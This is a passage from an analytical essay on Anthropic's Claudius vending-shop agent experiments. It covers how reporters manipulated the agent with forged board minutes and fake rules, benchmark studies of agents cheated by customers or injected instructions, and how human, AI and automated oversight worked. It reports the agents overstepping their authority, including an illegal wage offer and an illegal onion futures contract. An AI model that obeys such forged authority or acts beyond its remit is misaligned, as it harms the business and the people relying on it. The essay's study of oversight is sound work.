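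Some of these explanations would have been easy to check. Andon Labs could have restarted Claudius with an empty history and let Barry send his message again. If prices had dropped to zero a second time, that would have ruled out the context window as the cause. Neither company reports having tried this, so the context window's role in the newsroom remains a guess.

### A company that grades its own test

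Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest in announcing that the test had gone well, because it had built the model and chosen the test. The conflict matters less than it might because Stern reported on the experiment independently and was free to call it a complete disaster, which she did.

The more serious problem is that this standard would let Anthropic claim success whether the shop made or lost money, since a profit would show progress and a loss would show what to fix. One commenter on Hacker News made roughly this point, writing that the company "can't really lose here" because it could always add ordinary rules until the shop made money and then announce that the agent worked.

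A stress test can fail, though, if its owner learns nothing new from it, and by that standard the newsroom run did only moderately well. Anthropic already knew that people could talk Claudius into discounts and free goods, and that they could manipulate votes it ran. When Claudius held a vote in Anthropic's office to name the new CEO agent, an employee convinced it, with no evidence, that an entire part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a human employee called Mihir was the actual CEO, and the people running the project had to take back control. On Latent Space, Petersson recalls that another voter claimed Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had pledged the support of every Apple employee, and Claudius counted about 164,000 extra votes.

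Long's coup exploited a weakness that Anthropic had already seen. Her forged documents were a new method, though, and the newsroom provided useful evidence that outsiders could bring down the whole shop within weeks, whereas the office pranks had mostly cost it individual sales. Graham's talk of things to fix would be easier to believe if Anthropic had listed the repairs that followed, but its December report covers the newsroom in a single paragraph and refers readers to the Journal for the rest.

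### The publicity objection

Other critics doubt that the run was a test at all. In *Prepare for That Stupid World*, the engineer and writer Ploum (2025) calls the Journal's video "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic. In Ploum's view, the jokes convey that AI is clumsy but lovable, that it will soon be everywhere, and that people had better get used to it. Ploum also asks why anyone would want a chatbot in a snack machine when people still have to stock the shelves and automatic vending has worked for nearly a century.

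Several readers on Hacker News replied that this mistakes the experiment's purpose, which wasn't to sell a talking vending machine. Claudius replaced the manager, who decides what to stock and how to price it, and employing a person to do that full-time for one fridge would be far too expensive. This reply seems right, but it doesn't address the accusation that the experiment was advertising.

Another Hacker News reader made a subtler version of the charge and thought the story was great marketing because Claudius did so badly. In this reader's view, people enjoy pointing out Anthropic's failures with a snack machine, and meanwhile they accept without argument that Claude is good at many other things. AdExchanger, which covers the advertising business, was less sure that the publicity was good. It asked why Anthropic would test the agent on journalists "of all people", at a time when companies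 were trying to make money from agents with similar faults.

Anthropic very probably did want the attention, but that motive is a reason to doubt some claims more than others. A newspaper reported the newsroom's embarrassing failures, and the basic facts are not in dispute. The flattering claims are about the office shops, where Anthropic controlled the setting, employed the customers and chose which charts to publish. Anyone who takes the publicity objection seriously should therefore doubt the reported profits from those shops more than the report that the newsroom's shop gave away a PlayStation.

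### "One day"

Graham predicted that an agent like Claudius would make money "one day", but he didn't say when, how much or from what kind of customers, so no failure could prove him wrong. In Futurism, Wilkins contrasted Graham's phrase "enormous progress" with his own verdict that the run was a catastrophe "by every possible metric".

The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Wilkins is describing how well Claudius performed and Graham is describing how fast such agents are improving. Long needed a cleverer attack to defeat the second version, which is modest evidence of improvement. But the newsroom experiment provides no evidence for Graham's claim that earlier models would have done far worse, since nobody tested one there. Anthropic's June forecasts are a fairer basis for judging the company, because they named specific fixes and could have turned out wrong.

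Anthropic and its critics largely agree that Claudius was not ready in December 2025. In its own report, Anthropic asked whether the agent was now fit to run a vending machine in the reader's workplace and answered "Not quite." It wrote that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both to carry boxes and to get out of trouble with customers. Feldman similarly advised small-business owners not to hand over the business just yet. Anthropic and its critics disagree about what comes next. Anthropic wrote in the same report that agents were "on the cusp" of running a business by themselves.

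## How hostile customers and small sums limit the evidence

Claudius's customers in the newsroom were nearly 70 journalists, many of them competing to outwit it, and its shop opened with $1,000. Most businesses have more honest customers and more money to lose, and both differences limit what they can learn from the newsroom run about using an agent.

### Failures without a count of attempts

In red-teaming, attackers try one approach after another until something works, and then report what worked. This is a good way to find out whether a failure is possible, because one success proves it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement, which is harder. To measure how often a system fails, testers must count the attempts as well as the successes, and the attempts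 must resemble those the system will meet in use.

Nobody published such a count for the newsroom. Stern's article, which To Vima reprinted, describes the tricks that worked and one that nearly did, an attempt to get fresh emu eggs. It also mentions that both versions of Claudius refused requests but doesn't give a number, so Claudius might have refused ten attempts for each one that succeeded, or several hundred.

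The missing count matters because the reporters were persistent. Suppose that every attempt has the same small chance p of succeeding, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)^K

An agent that resists nearly every attempt to manipulate it can still fail if a reporter keeps trying. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Long and Claudius exchanged more than 140 messages. If about half were hers, a 1% chance per message would have given her roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once. Her real odds may have been quite different, since each message built on the story so far.

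The same thing happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat, a small and fairly old open model, 160 requests that another team had classed as harmful. The other team had reported that 31% succeeded on the first try. When Chouldechova and colleagues set the model to answer more randomly and repeated each request 50 times without rewording it, 83% succeeded at least once.

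*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules. Just over 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers then tested the models on a subset of the attacks. One try produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten tries produced nearly all of them on most models. So an agent's failure rate could look like 3% or nearly 100%, depending on which attacks people use and how many tries they get.

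*Attack Atlas* (2024), a paper on red-teaming from the practitioner's side, treats successful attacks on language models as expected and recommends judging the risk by how likely they are in real use. For a shop, that likelihood is the share of customers who attack multiplied by the share of attacks that work. In the newsroom, the share of attackers was abnormally high, and nobody measured how many of their attacks worked.

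Even a low failure rate would not have made Claudius safe, because a single failure could affect every customer. Someone who fools a human cashier usually leaves with one bag of goods, but Barry's message led Claudius to set every price to zero for the whole newsroom.

### The same agent with different customers

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the newsroom and Anthropic's own offices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash ran shops in both. In the offices, the shops mostly stopped losing money. In the newsroom, the second version started after about a week, had roughly two weeks to run, and ended with everything free. The agents were much the same, so the customers are the obvious explanation for the different results.

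Anthropic reports that Claudius got much better at "good-faith business interactions", such as finding products, setting prices that left a margin and completing sales. However, staff who set out to trick it still could.

Several things spoil the comparison, though:

- Office staff played tricks too. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These were not a sample of honest customers.
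- The versions differed. The newsroom switched from the oldest setup to a newer one in a single step, while Anthropic says its offices had no clean break between the two phases.
- The spending rules differed. Only in the newsroom could Claudius place small orders without a person.
- There was only one newsroom, and it had the kiosk for three weeks. The office project ran for months, so Anthropic had time to notice mistakes and rewrite the prompts.
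- Nobody gave the same job to a human shopkeeper.

The staff's tricks made the office results worse than they would have been with honest customers, so hostile customers may have a larger effect than the comparison suggests. But the human check on purchases and the months of corrections made the office results better.

The most serious gap is probably the lack of a human comparison. A temporary worker running the shop with the same $1,000, Slack channel and reporters would have shown how much damage any shopkeeper would have suffered. The worker would hardly have fallen for the Soviet story, but companies regularly lose money because an employee obeyed a forged message from the boss. Critics tend to compare Claudius with a sensible and rather suspicious shopkeeper, but nobody has tested how such a person would have done.

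Anthropic later ran a different trading experiment with its own staff, and nobody was trying to break it. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week in December 2025, AI agents bargained for them over Slack without asking anyone for approval. In the run that counted, where every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees rated the deals as fair on average, and then met to hand over the goods.

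This is some evidence that agents can trade tolerably well among people of goodwill, but it is little evidence about how well they can run a shop. The agents held no stock and bargained only with other Claude agents, and no human could send them a forged document partway through. Anthropic says it did not make the market "especially competitive or adversarial" and does not think people should deploy agents without any human approval.

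Project Deal also revealed a weakness that pranksters would not have found. In two parallel runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the average price was only about $20, yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Everyone in the newsroom noticed the free snacks, but a shop could lose money through weaker bargaining for months without anyone noticing.

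### How far one failure should move an opinion

A made-up example shows why the newsroom run gives much more evidence about Claudius's robustness than about its competence. In it, someone starts out giving a 50% chance that Claudius is competent and a 50% chance that it is robust. The reporters then attack, and the shop fails.

How much the failure should change each belief depends on how surprising it would be if the claim were true. Suppose that a competent agent would fail under an attack like this 80% of the time, because being good at pricing crisps is little protection against forged board papers, and that an incompetent one would fail 95% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new belief in competence:

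(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

So belief in competence falls from 50% to about 46%, which is hardly a change at all.

For robustness, suppose that a robust agent would fail 5% of the time and a fragile one 95%:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

Belief in robustness falls from 50% to 5%.

The 80% figure is the weakest assumption here. A critic could object that any competent shopkeeper would have dismissed the Soviet story, and put the figure at 40%. Belief in competence would then drop to about 30%, which is a real change but still far smaller than the change for robustness. The objection is reasonable for Long's first trick but less so for her board papers, which were harder to see through.

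The second version's collapse could count as further evidence. If the two failures were independent, belief in competence would fall to about 41% and belief in robustness to well under 1%. They were not really independent, since the same reporter brought down two Claude models in the same office, so the second failure should lower both beliefs by less.

The 5% figure assumes that a robust agent would have only a 5% chance of failing during the whole run, however many times the reporters tried. "Robust" could instead mean that an agent gave way to only one attempt in 100. By the earlier formula, such an agent would still have a 76% chance of failing at least once in 140 attempts, or about two from each reporter. Even if the alternative were an agent certain to fail, seeing Claudius fail would lower the probability that it was robust in this weaker sense only from 50% to about 43%. The stricter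 meaning is more useful for Claudius because a single successful attempt was enough to empty the shop.

### Cheats in ordinary trade

Claudius's failures with hostile customers in the newsroom still count against it. Any business that deals with the public meets people who lie to get a refund, and a company that puts an agent on its website cannot choose who talks to it. It therefore matters how often agents fail when customers cheat.

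*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested several AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the newsroom's second version. The study simulated a market where AI agents shop for customers among restaurants and building contractors that other AI agents represent. Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the shopping agents through the business descriptions, for example with false credentials or text posing as system instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid these businesses, and some attacks diverted every payment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no susceptibility to any of the attacks.

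The attacks were very different, which helps explain why that result looks odd next to the boardroom coup. The dishonest descriptions were fixed pieces of text, while Long could watch how the agents reacted and try something better. The shopping agents also had a clear standard to apply, finding the cheapest business that met all the customer's needs, whereas Claudius had to work out who was in charge of it. Someone who had read only Bansal and colleagues would think Sonnet 4.5 very hard to fool, the opposite of what Stern's account suggests.

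The same market exposed a weakness unrelated to cheating. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. An agent can evidently be good at spotting fraud but poor at comparing prices, so neither a low manipulation rate nor the newsroom trial shows whether it is competent.

For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages in which customers try to get something the company's rules forbid, and sent them to five models playing customer-service agents in ten kinds of business. The customers succeeded 6.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.1 and 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, after adjusting for the kind of business. Success rates varied even more by kind of business, from about 2% for a second-hand marketplace to about 56% for airline support.

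Zhang judged only the agent's first reply, so these rates probably understate what a stubborn customer could get. But the agents had no tools, so a "success" meant the agent agreed in writing to something improper, and no money moved.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for separating competence from robustness. It tested six models in the same simulated retail job, with 33 tools, a customer database and a written store policy. Another AI model played the customers. Each dishonest task had at least one honest counterpart. In one pair, the dishonest customer wanted a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval, and the honest customer wanted a refund on a gift card already on the account. The dishonest customers could not see the store policy, but they could change their approach after each refusal.

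The table gives the share of honest requests that each model completed and its failure rate against three kinds of dishonest customer. The first kind improvised. The second had a prepared story and a set of tactics, and kept going after refusals. The third did the same, after the agent had dealt with an unrelated honest request in the same conversation.

| Model | Honest requests completed | Failures: improvising cheat | Failures: prepared, persistent cheat | Failures: persistent cheat after an honest request |
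|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88% | 23% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 29% | 47% | 64% |

The first three are 2026 models, much newer than anything in the newsroom, and they handled honest customers well. They still failed against about a third of the persistent cheats. Anthropic described the same gap between competence and robustness in its own shops, but this test controlled the customers. The last column is worrying for any shop with regular customers, since most of them will have bought something honestly before they try to cheat.

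These failure rates of about a third include more than successful cheating. After giving up on the cheat, the simulated customer usually asked for something legitimate, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted a failure if the agent did not deliver it. This is a sensible way to score a customer-service agent, but it makes the figures a poor estimate of how often cheating succeeded.

The averages also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. There were only 17 basic scenarios, each in nine versions with different names and details. The three newest models failed every version of two scenarios. They never failed another, about returning goods after the deadline, although the other three models failed it at least 89% of the time. It would be more useful for a shop owner to know which requests their agent always gets wrong than to know its average.

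The column for honest requests matters more than it first seems. If one customer in 100 were a persistent cheat and the rest were honest, mishandled honest requests would outnumber failures against cheats by between nine and nineteen to one at the rates of the three newest models.

Failing an honest customer and being cheated by a dishonest one do different amounts of harm. None of the three models broke the store's policy while serving honest customers, so their failures there were problems such as an unfinished refund or an unnecessary transfer to a human. A customer who successfully cheats the shop costs it money and may well return the next day with others.

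Honest customers can also suffer when agents judge disputes badly. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested agents that ruled on shopping and content-moderation cases and let users appeal. Dishonest appeals readily overturned correct decisions, which would lose a shop money. When the agent had made a mistake and the user supplied valid evidence, three of the four models never fully corrected it, and the fourth did so 11.1% of the time. In some cases the agent accepted the evidence in its reasoning but failed to act on it.

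The number of cheats an agent faces can also vary. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market in which AI sellers knew the quality of their goods and buyers had to rely on advertisements and ratings. The sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system without being told to, and they deceived buyers less when the market enforced warrants, a form of guarantee. An agent that orders stock may therefore face deception from suppliers' agents even if every human customer is honest, and the amount will depend partly on the penalties.

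### What a loss of $1,000 can show

The small sums in the newsroom changed how everyone behaved. The reporters had permission to attack the shop, and the worst they could do was waste some of Anthropic's money. An employee who forged board minutes to get free goods from a real company would risk losing their job and possibly a criminal charge. That risk deters most people, but the reporters didn't face it.

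Larger sums, however, would also attract a different kind of attacker. The reporters wanted snacks and a good story, so they worked in a shared Slack channel where everyone could watch. A professional thief would want money, be more patient, and try to go unnoticed. It is unclear which group an agent would handle better, and the newsroom run doesn't help answer that.

With so little at risk, Anthropic could also reasonably leave out attack-screening software and use a model with fewer guardrails. The kiosk's only physical security was a makeshift camera that Stern had bolted to the top. A company that gave an agent control of a million dollars would presumably add spending limits, identity checks and alarms. The newsroom run lacked these safeguards, so it provides very little evidence of how an agent would perform with them.

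The extra protection might not have been enough either. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two published software guards, which check an agent's proposed actions against store policy and block the ones that break it. On average across the six models, one guard cut the failure rate against persistent cheats by about eight percentage points and the other by about nine, leaving it at around 30%.

The size of the loss is almost meaningless as a measure of how badly the agent behaved, so the fact that it lost only $1,000 is a weak defence. Claudius could lose only what its owners had put in, plus the cost of any further orders somebody agreed to pay for. It would have lost less with $100 in the account, and the reporters might have asked for something more expensive than a PlayStation if there had been $10,000.

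The loss looks much worse as a proportion, since the first version got through at least its entire starting balance in about a week. But critics cannot conclude from this that an agent with a million dollars would lose a million unless they assume the same customers, the same lack of controls, and a model that treats large orders exactly as it treats small ones. A model might well be more suspicious of a request for $50,000 than of a request for crisps, but the newsroom run did not test this.

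### An illegal contract and an illegal wage

Some errors are serious whatever the sum, and the best examples come from Anthropic's office. A product engineer there asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash saw a problem. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and drew up terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the price had risen by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop.

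The deal was a bet on the price of onions, and the Onion Futures Act has banned onion futures in the United States since 1958. Another employee pointed this out, and Cash apologized and cancelled the deal. By then it had suggested using the same arrangement for other bulk goods.

Few human shopkeepers would know about the Onion Futures Act, so it seems harsh to blame the agents for missing it. They also made a more ordinary mistake, because a snack shop had no reason to take on the risk of rising onion prices, and the terms put no limit on what it might owe. The shop owned no onions, and if the price had tripled, it would have owed $520 on a $260 contract.

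In the other case, an employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked what they had taken so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage of $16.50. After a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the CEO would have had to approve the hire anyway.

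These episodes are better evidence about Claudius's competence than most of what happened in the newsroom. The engineer may have been setting a trap, but the request contained nothing false. The shoplifting report was one that any shop might get from a helpful customer. Claudius did not recognise that some business decisions have legal limits, or that hiring people was outside its job. Nobody had to persuade it that it was somebody else, or wear it down over hours of conversation, to produce these mistakes.

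Both cases are more serious than the live fish, even though the sums were tiny and neither plan went ahead, because a $260 contract can be just as illegal as a $260,000 one. An agent that offered an illegal wage to one person over Slack could make the same offer to a hundred job applicants, which would give the employer a much bigger legal problem.

Spending limits would not necessarily contain errors like these. Anthropic's office agents could not pay for anything without a human, but both plans were promises, and the onion contract would have required no payment until January at the earliest. Promises can still be expensive, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. The newsroom's $80 limit applied only to orders, so even strict enforcement would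 not have stopped Claudius from agreeing to the onion deal.

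## Whether human oversight would have prevented the losses

The newsroom kiosk had human oversight from the start and lost its money anyway. Stern stocked the shelves and logged the inventory, and while the first version of Claudius was running, she also had to approve each purchase. During the second version, she could read Claudius and Seymour Cash's private chat about the business. Andon Labs could switch both agents off, and did so at the end of the three weeks.

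The PlayStation 5, the fish and the wine arrived during the first version, when Claudius could not buy anything without Stern's approval. Claudius only got its allowance of $80 per order in the second version, so that limit did not apply to the console. Stern doesn't describe approving the console, but under the rules she sets out, the order needed her consent. The reported loss of more than $1,000 therefore built up while a person was approving every purchase beforehand, which is the kind of supervision that some critics later called for.

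Stern had little reason to refuse, since the money wasn't hers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on how people's oversight of agents weakens, recommends "role separation", where the person who approves an agent's output does not also benefit from it. Many companies already do this for purchasing, so an employee who wants a new laptop does not sign the order for it. Stern approved purchases for her own colleagues and had a story to write about the experiment.

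Anthropic's offices had a stricter arrangement, in which a human made every payment. In the first trial there, Anthropic also had Andon Labs act as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so people handled the orders at that end too. The metal cubes still arrived, and Claudius sold them below cost. Someone approving an order has no particular reason to object to metal cubes that customers have asked for, and the loss came only later, when Claudius set the price.

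Nobody had to approve Claudius's prices in the newsroom either, and the shop lost money when Claudius gave its stock away. Buying a $500 console doesn't in itself lose $500, since the shop can sell it or send it back.

### Which control would have stopped which failure

Nobody reran the newsroom experiment with different controls, so the verdicts in this table are judgements based on Stern's account.

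| Failure | Approval beforehand | Monitoring afterwards | Fixed rule | Cost of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prices set to zero | Yes, if it had covered prices as well as purchases | Partly, depending on how soon someone noticed | Yes: the kiosk refuses any price below cost | A little programming, plus a person to mark down old stock |
| The PlayStation 5 | No: the order needed approval and still went through | Mostly: the newsroom returned it | Yes: a cap on each order or a list of permitted goods | Unusual but sensible orders have to wait for a person |
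| The forged board papers | Yes, if Anthropic or Andon Labs had to confirm any change of control | Yes, if the person watching had wanted to step in | Yes, as far as the money goes: a minimum price applies whoever is in charge | A phone call on the rare occasions when control changes |
| The false message about cash | Yes, but a person would have to read every message | Too late: the colleague was already searching | Probably not: software can't easily recognise a false sentence | More than the harm was worth |

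A minimum price would have been the best safeguard, preventing most of the reported loss. Stern explains that the prices Claudius chose went straight to the kiosk's touch screen. Ordinary software could have checked them first and rejected any price below the item's cost, whatever Claudius believed about Moscow or Journal policy. Customers would have had to pay at least cost for the wine, and the console would have stayed in the cabinet until somebody bought it or sent it back.

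Claudius could have got around the rule by refunding purchases or handing out store credit, so the software would have to limit those too. The rule would also not prevent theft, because the cabinet had no lock. And a shop sometimes ought to sell below cost, for example when crisps are about to go out of date, so a person would need to be able to override the rule.

Monitoring would have worked better against Long's giveaway than against Barry's. Claudius announced the free-for-all in advance, so a supervisor who checked Slack once a day would probably have had time to cancel it. Barry's fake rule seems to have taken effect immediately, so the damage would have depended on how quickly the supervisor noticed and how much stock was left.

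People can also undo some mistakes more easily than others. The newsroom returned the console, which was the most expensive purchase, presumably for most of the price. But the fish was still living in the newsroom at the time of Stern's article.

In the boardroom coup, the agents were much more suspicious than most retellings suggest. In the exchange Stern quotes, Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Seymour Cash replied that its authority stood "until proven otherwise" and told Claudius to accept no instructions based on the minutes without confirmation. After the two agents discussed it for a while, Seymour Cash gave in.

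Both agents made the right decision and then abandoned it. They needed something to hold them to that decision. Better fraud detection would not have helped much, since they had already detected the fraud.

They also sought confirmation from the wrong people. Seymour Cash wanted to hear from Rob, Ashley, Caitlin or Joanna. Joanna was presumably Stern, and Rob was presumably Barry, who had already tricked Claudius into giving everything away. Long's forged minutes had named people from the Slack channel as directors, so Seymour Cash may well have taken these names from the forgery. When a supplier appears to send new bank details, companies guard against this sort of fraud by calling the supplier on a number they already have, not one given in the message. The kiosk's equivalent was to contact Anthropic or Andon Labs.

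A human could have ended the coup too. Stern had access to the agents' chat, and Seymour Cash had apparently named her as someone who could settle the question. Her article doesn't mention anyone answering. Not answering would be reasonable in an experiment, because an observer who corrects every mistake never finds out what the agent would have done. But it also made the experiment a very weak test of human oversight, since the people who could intervene had little reason to.

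The false message about cash is probably the only failure worth tolerating. It led one colleague to waste some time looking at the side of the machine. A notice saying that Claudius could not handle cash would have solved most of the problem, and paying somebody to read every message to catch similar errors would have cost far more than the errors did.

### Seymour Cash's record in Anthropic's office

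The newsroom's second version had an AI supervisor, Seymour Cash, and there is a much longer record of its performance in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic introduced it partly to stop Claudius from giving out discounts and free items indiscriminately. Seymour Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a shared Slack channel. Seymour Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

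Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. But it approved about eight requests for every one it refused, so it must have granted more than 800, or roughly 89%.

Some of the giveaways also shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. A refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does, so whether the shop gained overall depends on how many discounts and refunds it gave before, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose a typical discount cost the shop $1 and a typical refund $5. Cutting discounts by 80% would save 80 cents for every discount the shop used to give, while tripling refunds would cost an extra $10 for every refund it used to make. The change would save money only if discounts had originally outnumbered refunds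 by more than 12.5 to one.

Anthropic wrote that the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO, and that the CEO's pressure might even have been a hindrance. The agents also sometimes spent the whole night messaging each other about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic eventually curbed with firmer prompts.

Its main explanation is that Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model and so shared many weaknesses. Suppose, for illustration, that Claudius falls for 10% of customers' tricks. If a supervisor with unrelated weaknesses missed 10% of those, only 1% of all tricks would succeed. But a supervisor running on the same model would tend to fall for the same tricks, and the ones that reach it have already fooled Claudius. If it missed 80% of them, 8% of all tricks would still succeed, only slightly fewer than the 10% that would succeed with no supervisor.

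The way the two agents communicated probably made this worse. Claudius presented the customers' requests to Seymour Cash, and the two could discuss them at length. A second opinion is less useful when the reviewer has heard only the first person's version, and even less useful when the two can keep talking until they agree.

Clothius, the agent that designed branded goods, was a more successful addition. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had its own job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Clothius took on some of the work rather than supervising Claudius, so its success is little evidence of whether a better AI supervisor would have worked.

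### Why required checks helped more

Anthropic says that making Claudius follow procedures was one of its most effective changes. In the first office trial, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Anthropic then instructed it to look up both with its research tools before quoting. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

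This check probably worked better than a CEO because it brought in outside information. The supplier's price that Claudius looks up doesn't depend on how nicely the customer asked or on the model's tendency to be generous, whereas consulting Seymour Cash about a discount produces another judgement from the same model.

This finding is limited because Anthropic gives no separate figure for the procedure's effect. The procedure was also only an instruction in the prompt, and a determined customer might talk Claudius out of following it. And checking quotes doesn't prevent attacks that don't involve them. Long defeated the newsroom's second version without asking the price of anything, even though it used Anthropic's newer setup, which presumably included this procedure.

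### What a human reviewer would cost

A human supervisor would not share the model's blind spots, but people charge for their time. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

An agent handles 200 requests a week, and 2 of them are frauds that will succeed unless somebody stops them. A reviewer takes a minute over each request, so checking all of them takes 200 minutes, which at $30 an hour costs $100. The reviewer catches 80% of the frauds, or 1.6 a week on average. The review pays for itself only if the average fraud would have cost more than:

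$100 ÷ (2 × 0.8) = $62.50

This is a high threshold for a kiosk. A swindled bag of crisps costs the shop a dollar or two, and even a case of wine might cost less than $62.50, though a free games console costs well over that. The $100 is also a lot for a business this small. If Anthropic's office shops had hit Seymour Cash's sales target at a 50% margin, $100 would have been about a sixth of their weekly profit before other costs.

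The calculation changes if the reviewer checks only large orders. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests are for large orders and one of the two frauds is among them. Checking those 20 costs $10 and stops 0.8 frauds a week, so it saves money if the large fraud would have cost more than $12.50.

Suppose also that the large fraud would cost $150 and the small one $10. Checking every order would then save $128 a week and cost $100, for a gain of $28. The gain rises to $110 if only the large orders are checked, which saves $120 and costs $10, because the other 180 checks cost $90 and save only $8.

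Cheats can avoid an approval threshold by keeping each order below it. Stern mentions no limit on the total Claudius could spend, and twelve orders of $80 would have used $960 of a $1,000 balance without anyone approving them. A cap on total weekly spending would close this gap, and ordinary software can enforce it at almost no cost.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of human review because it leaves out the honest customers whom a reviewer would delay or wrongly refuse. The 80% catch rate is a more serious problem because it assumes that the reviewer is still paying attention by the 200th request.

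### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the evidence on human oversight of AI agents comes from programming, because agents were still rare in other kinds of work in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, which originally asked the user to approve each action by default.

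Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. To test whether they had, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

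Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. People caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, checking all 200 requests in the kiosk example would save money only if the average fraud cost more than about $368, rather than $62.50. Checking only the 20 large orders would save money if the average large fraud cost more than about $74. That threshold might be lower, since the reviewer would be less tired.

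These figures are probably too pessimistic about human review in a shop. A purchase request such as "One PlayStation 5, for marketing purposes" is easier to understand than a line of code, and the testers were not protecting their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was about to make the automated check the default for many customers. Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the check stops hidden malicious instructions.

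Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of this difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

The automated check succeeded where Seymour Cash failed. Both are software supervising an AI agent, but the check has a much narrower job. Seymour Cash had to run a business and could chat all night with the agent it was supposed to control. The check has no sales targets. It reviews one proposed action at a time to determine whether the action is destructive, hard to reverse or aimed at something outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking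 the user.

People still intervene while an agent is working. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from the same study that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring Agent Autonomy*.

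Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This may be sensible, because they have learned where the agent goes wrong, but it may also be partly fatigue. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. The paper warns against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of trust, which is relevant to any business that plans to give an agent more freedom once its manager has approved enough orders.

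*SWE-chat* (2026) provides figures from outside Anthropic, based on recorded coding sessions with real users. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and more often let it finish and then told it what to correct. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so a shop owner should probably not rely on the agent to notice when it needs help.

Correcting an agent afterwards suits programming better than running a shop, because people can often restore an earlier version of a file. A shop manager who discovers at five o'clock that everything has been free since noon can put the prices back up but is unlikely to recover the snacks already taken.

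### Giving people fewer and better decisions

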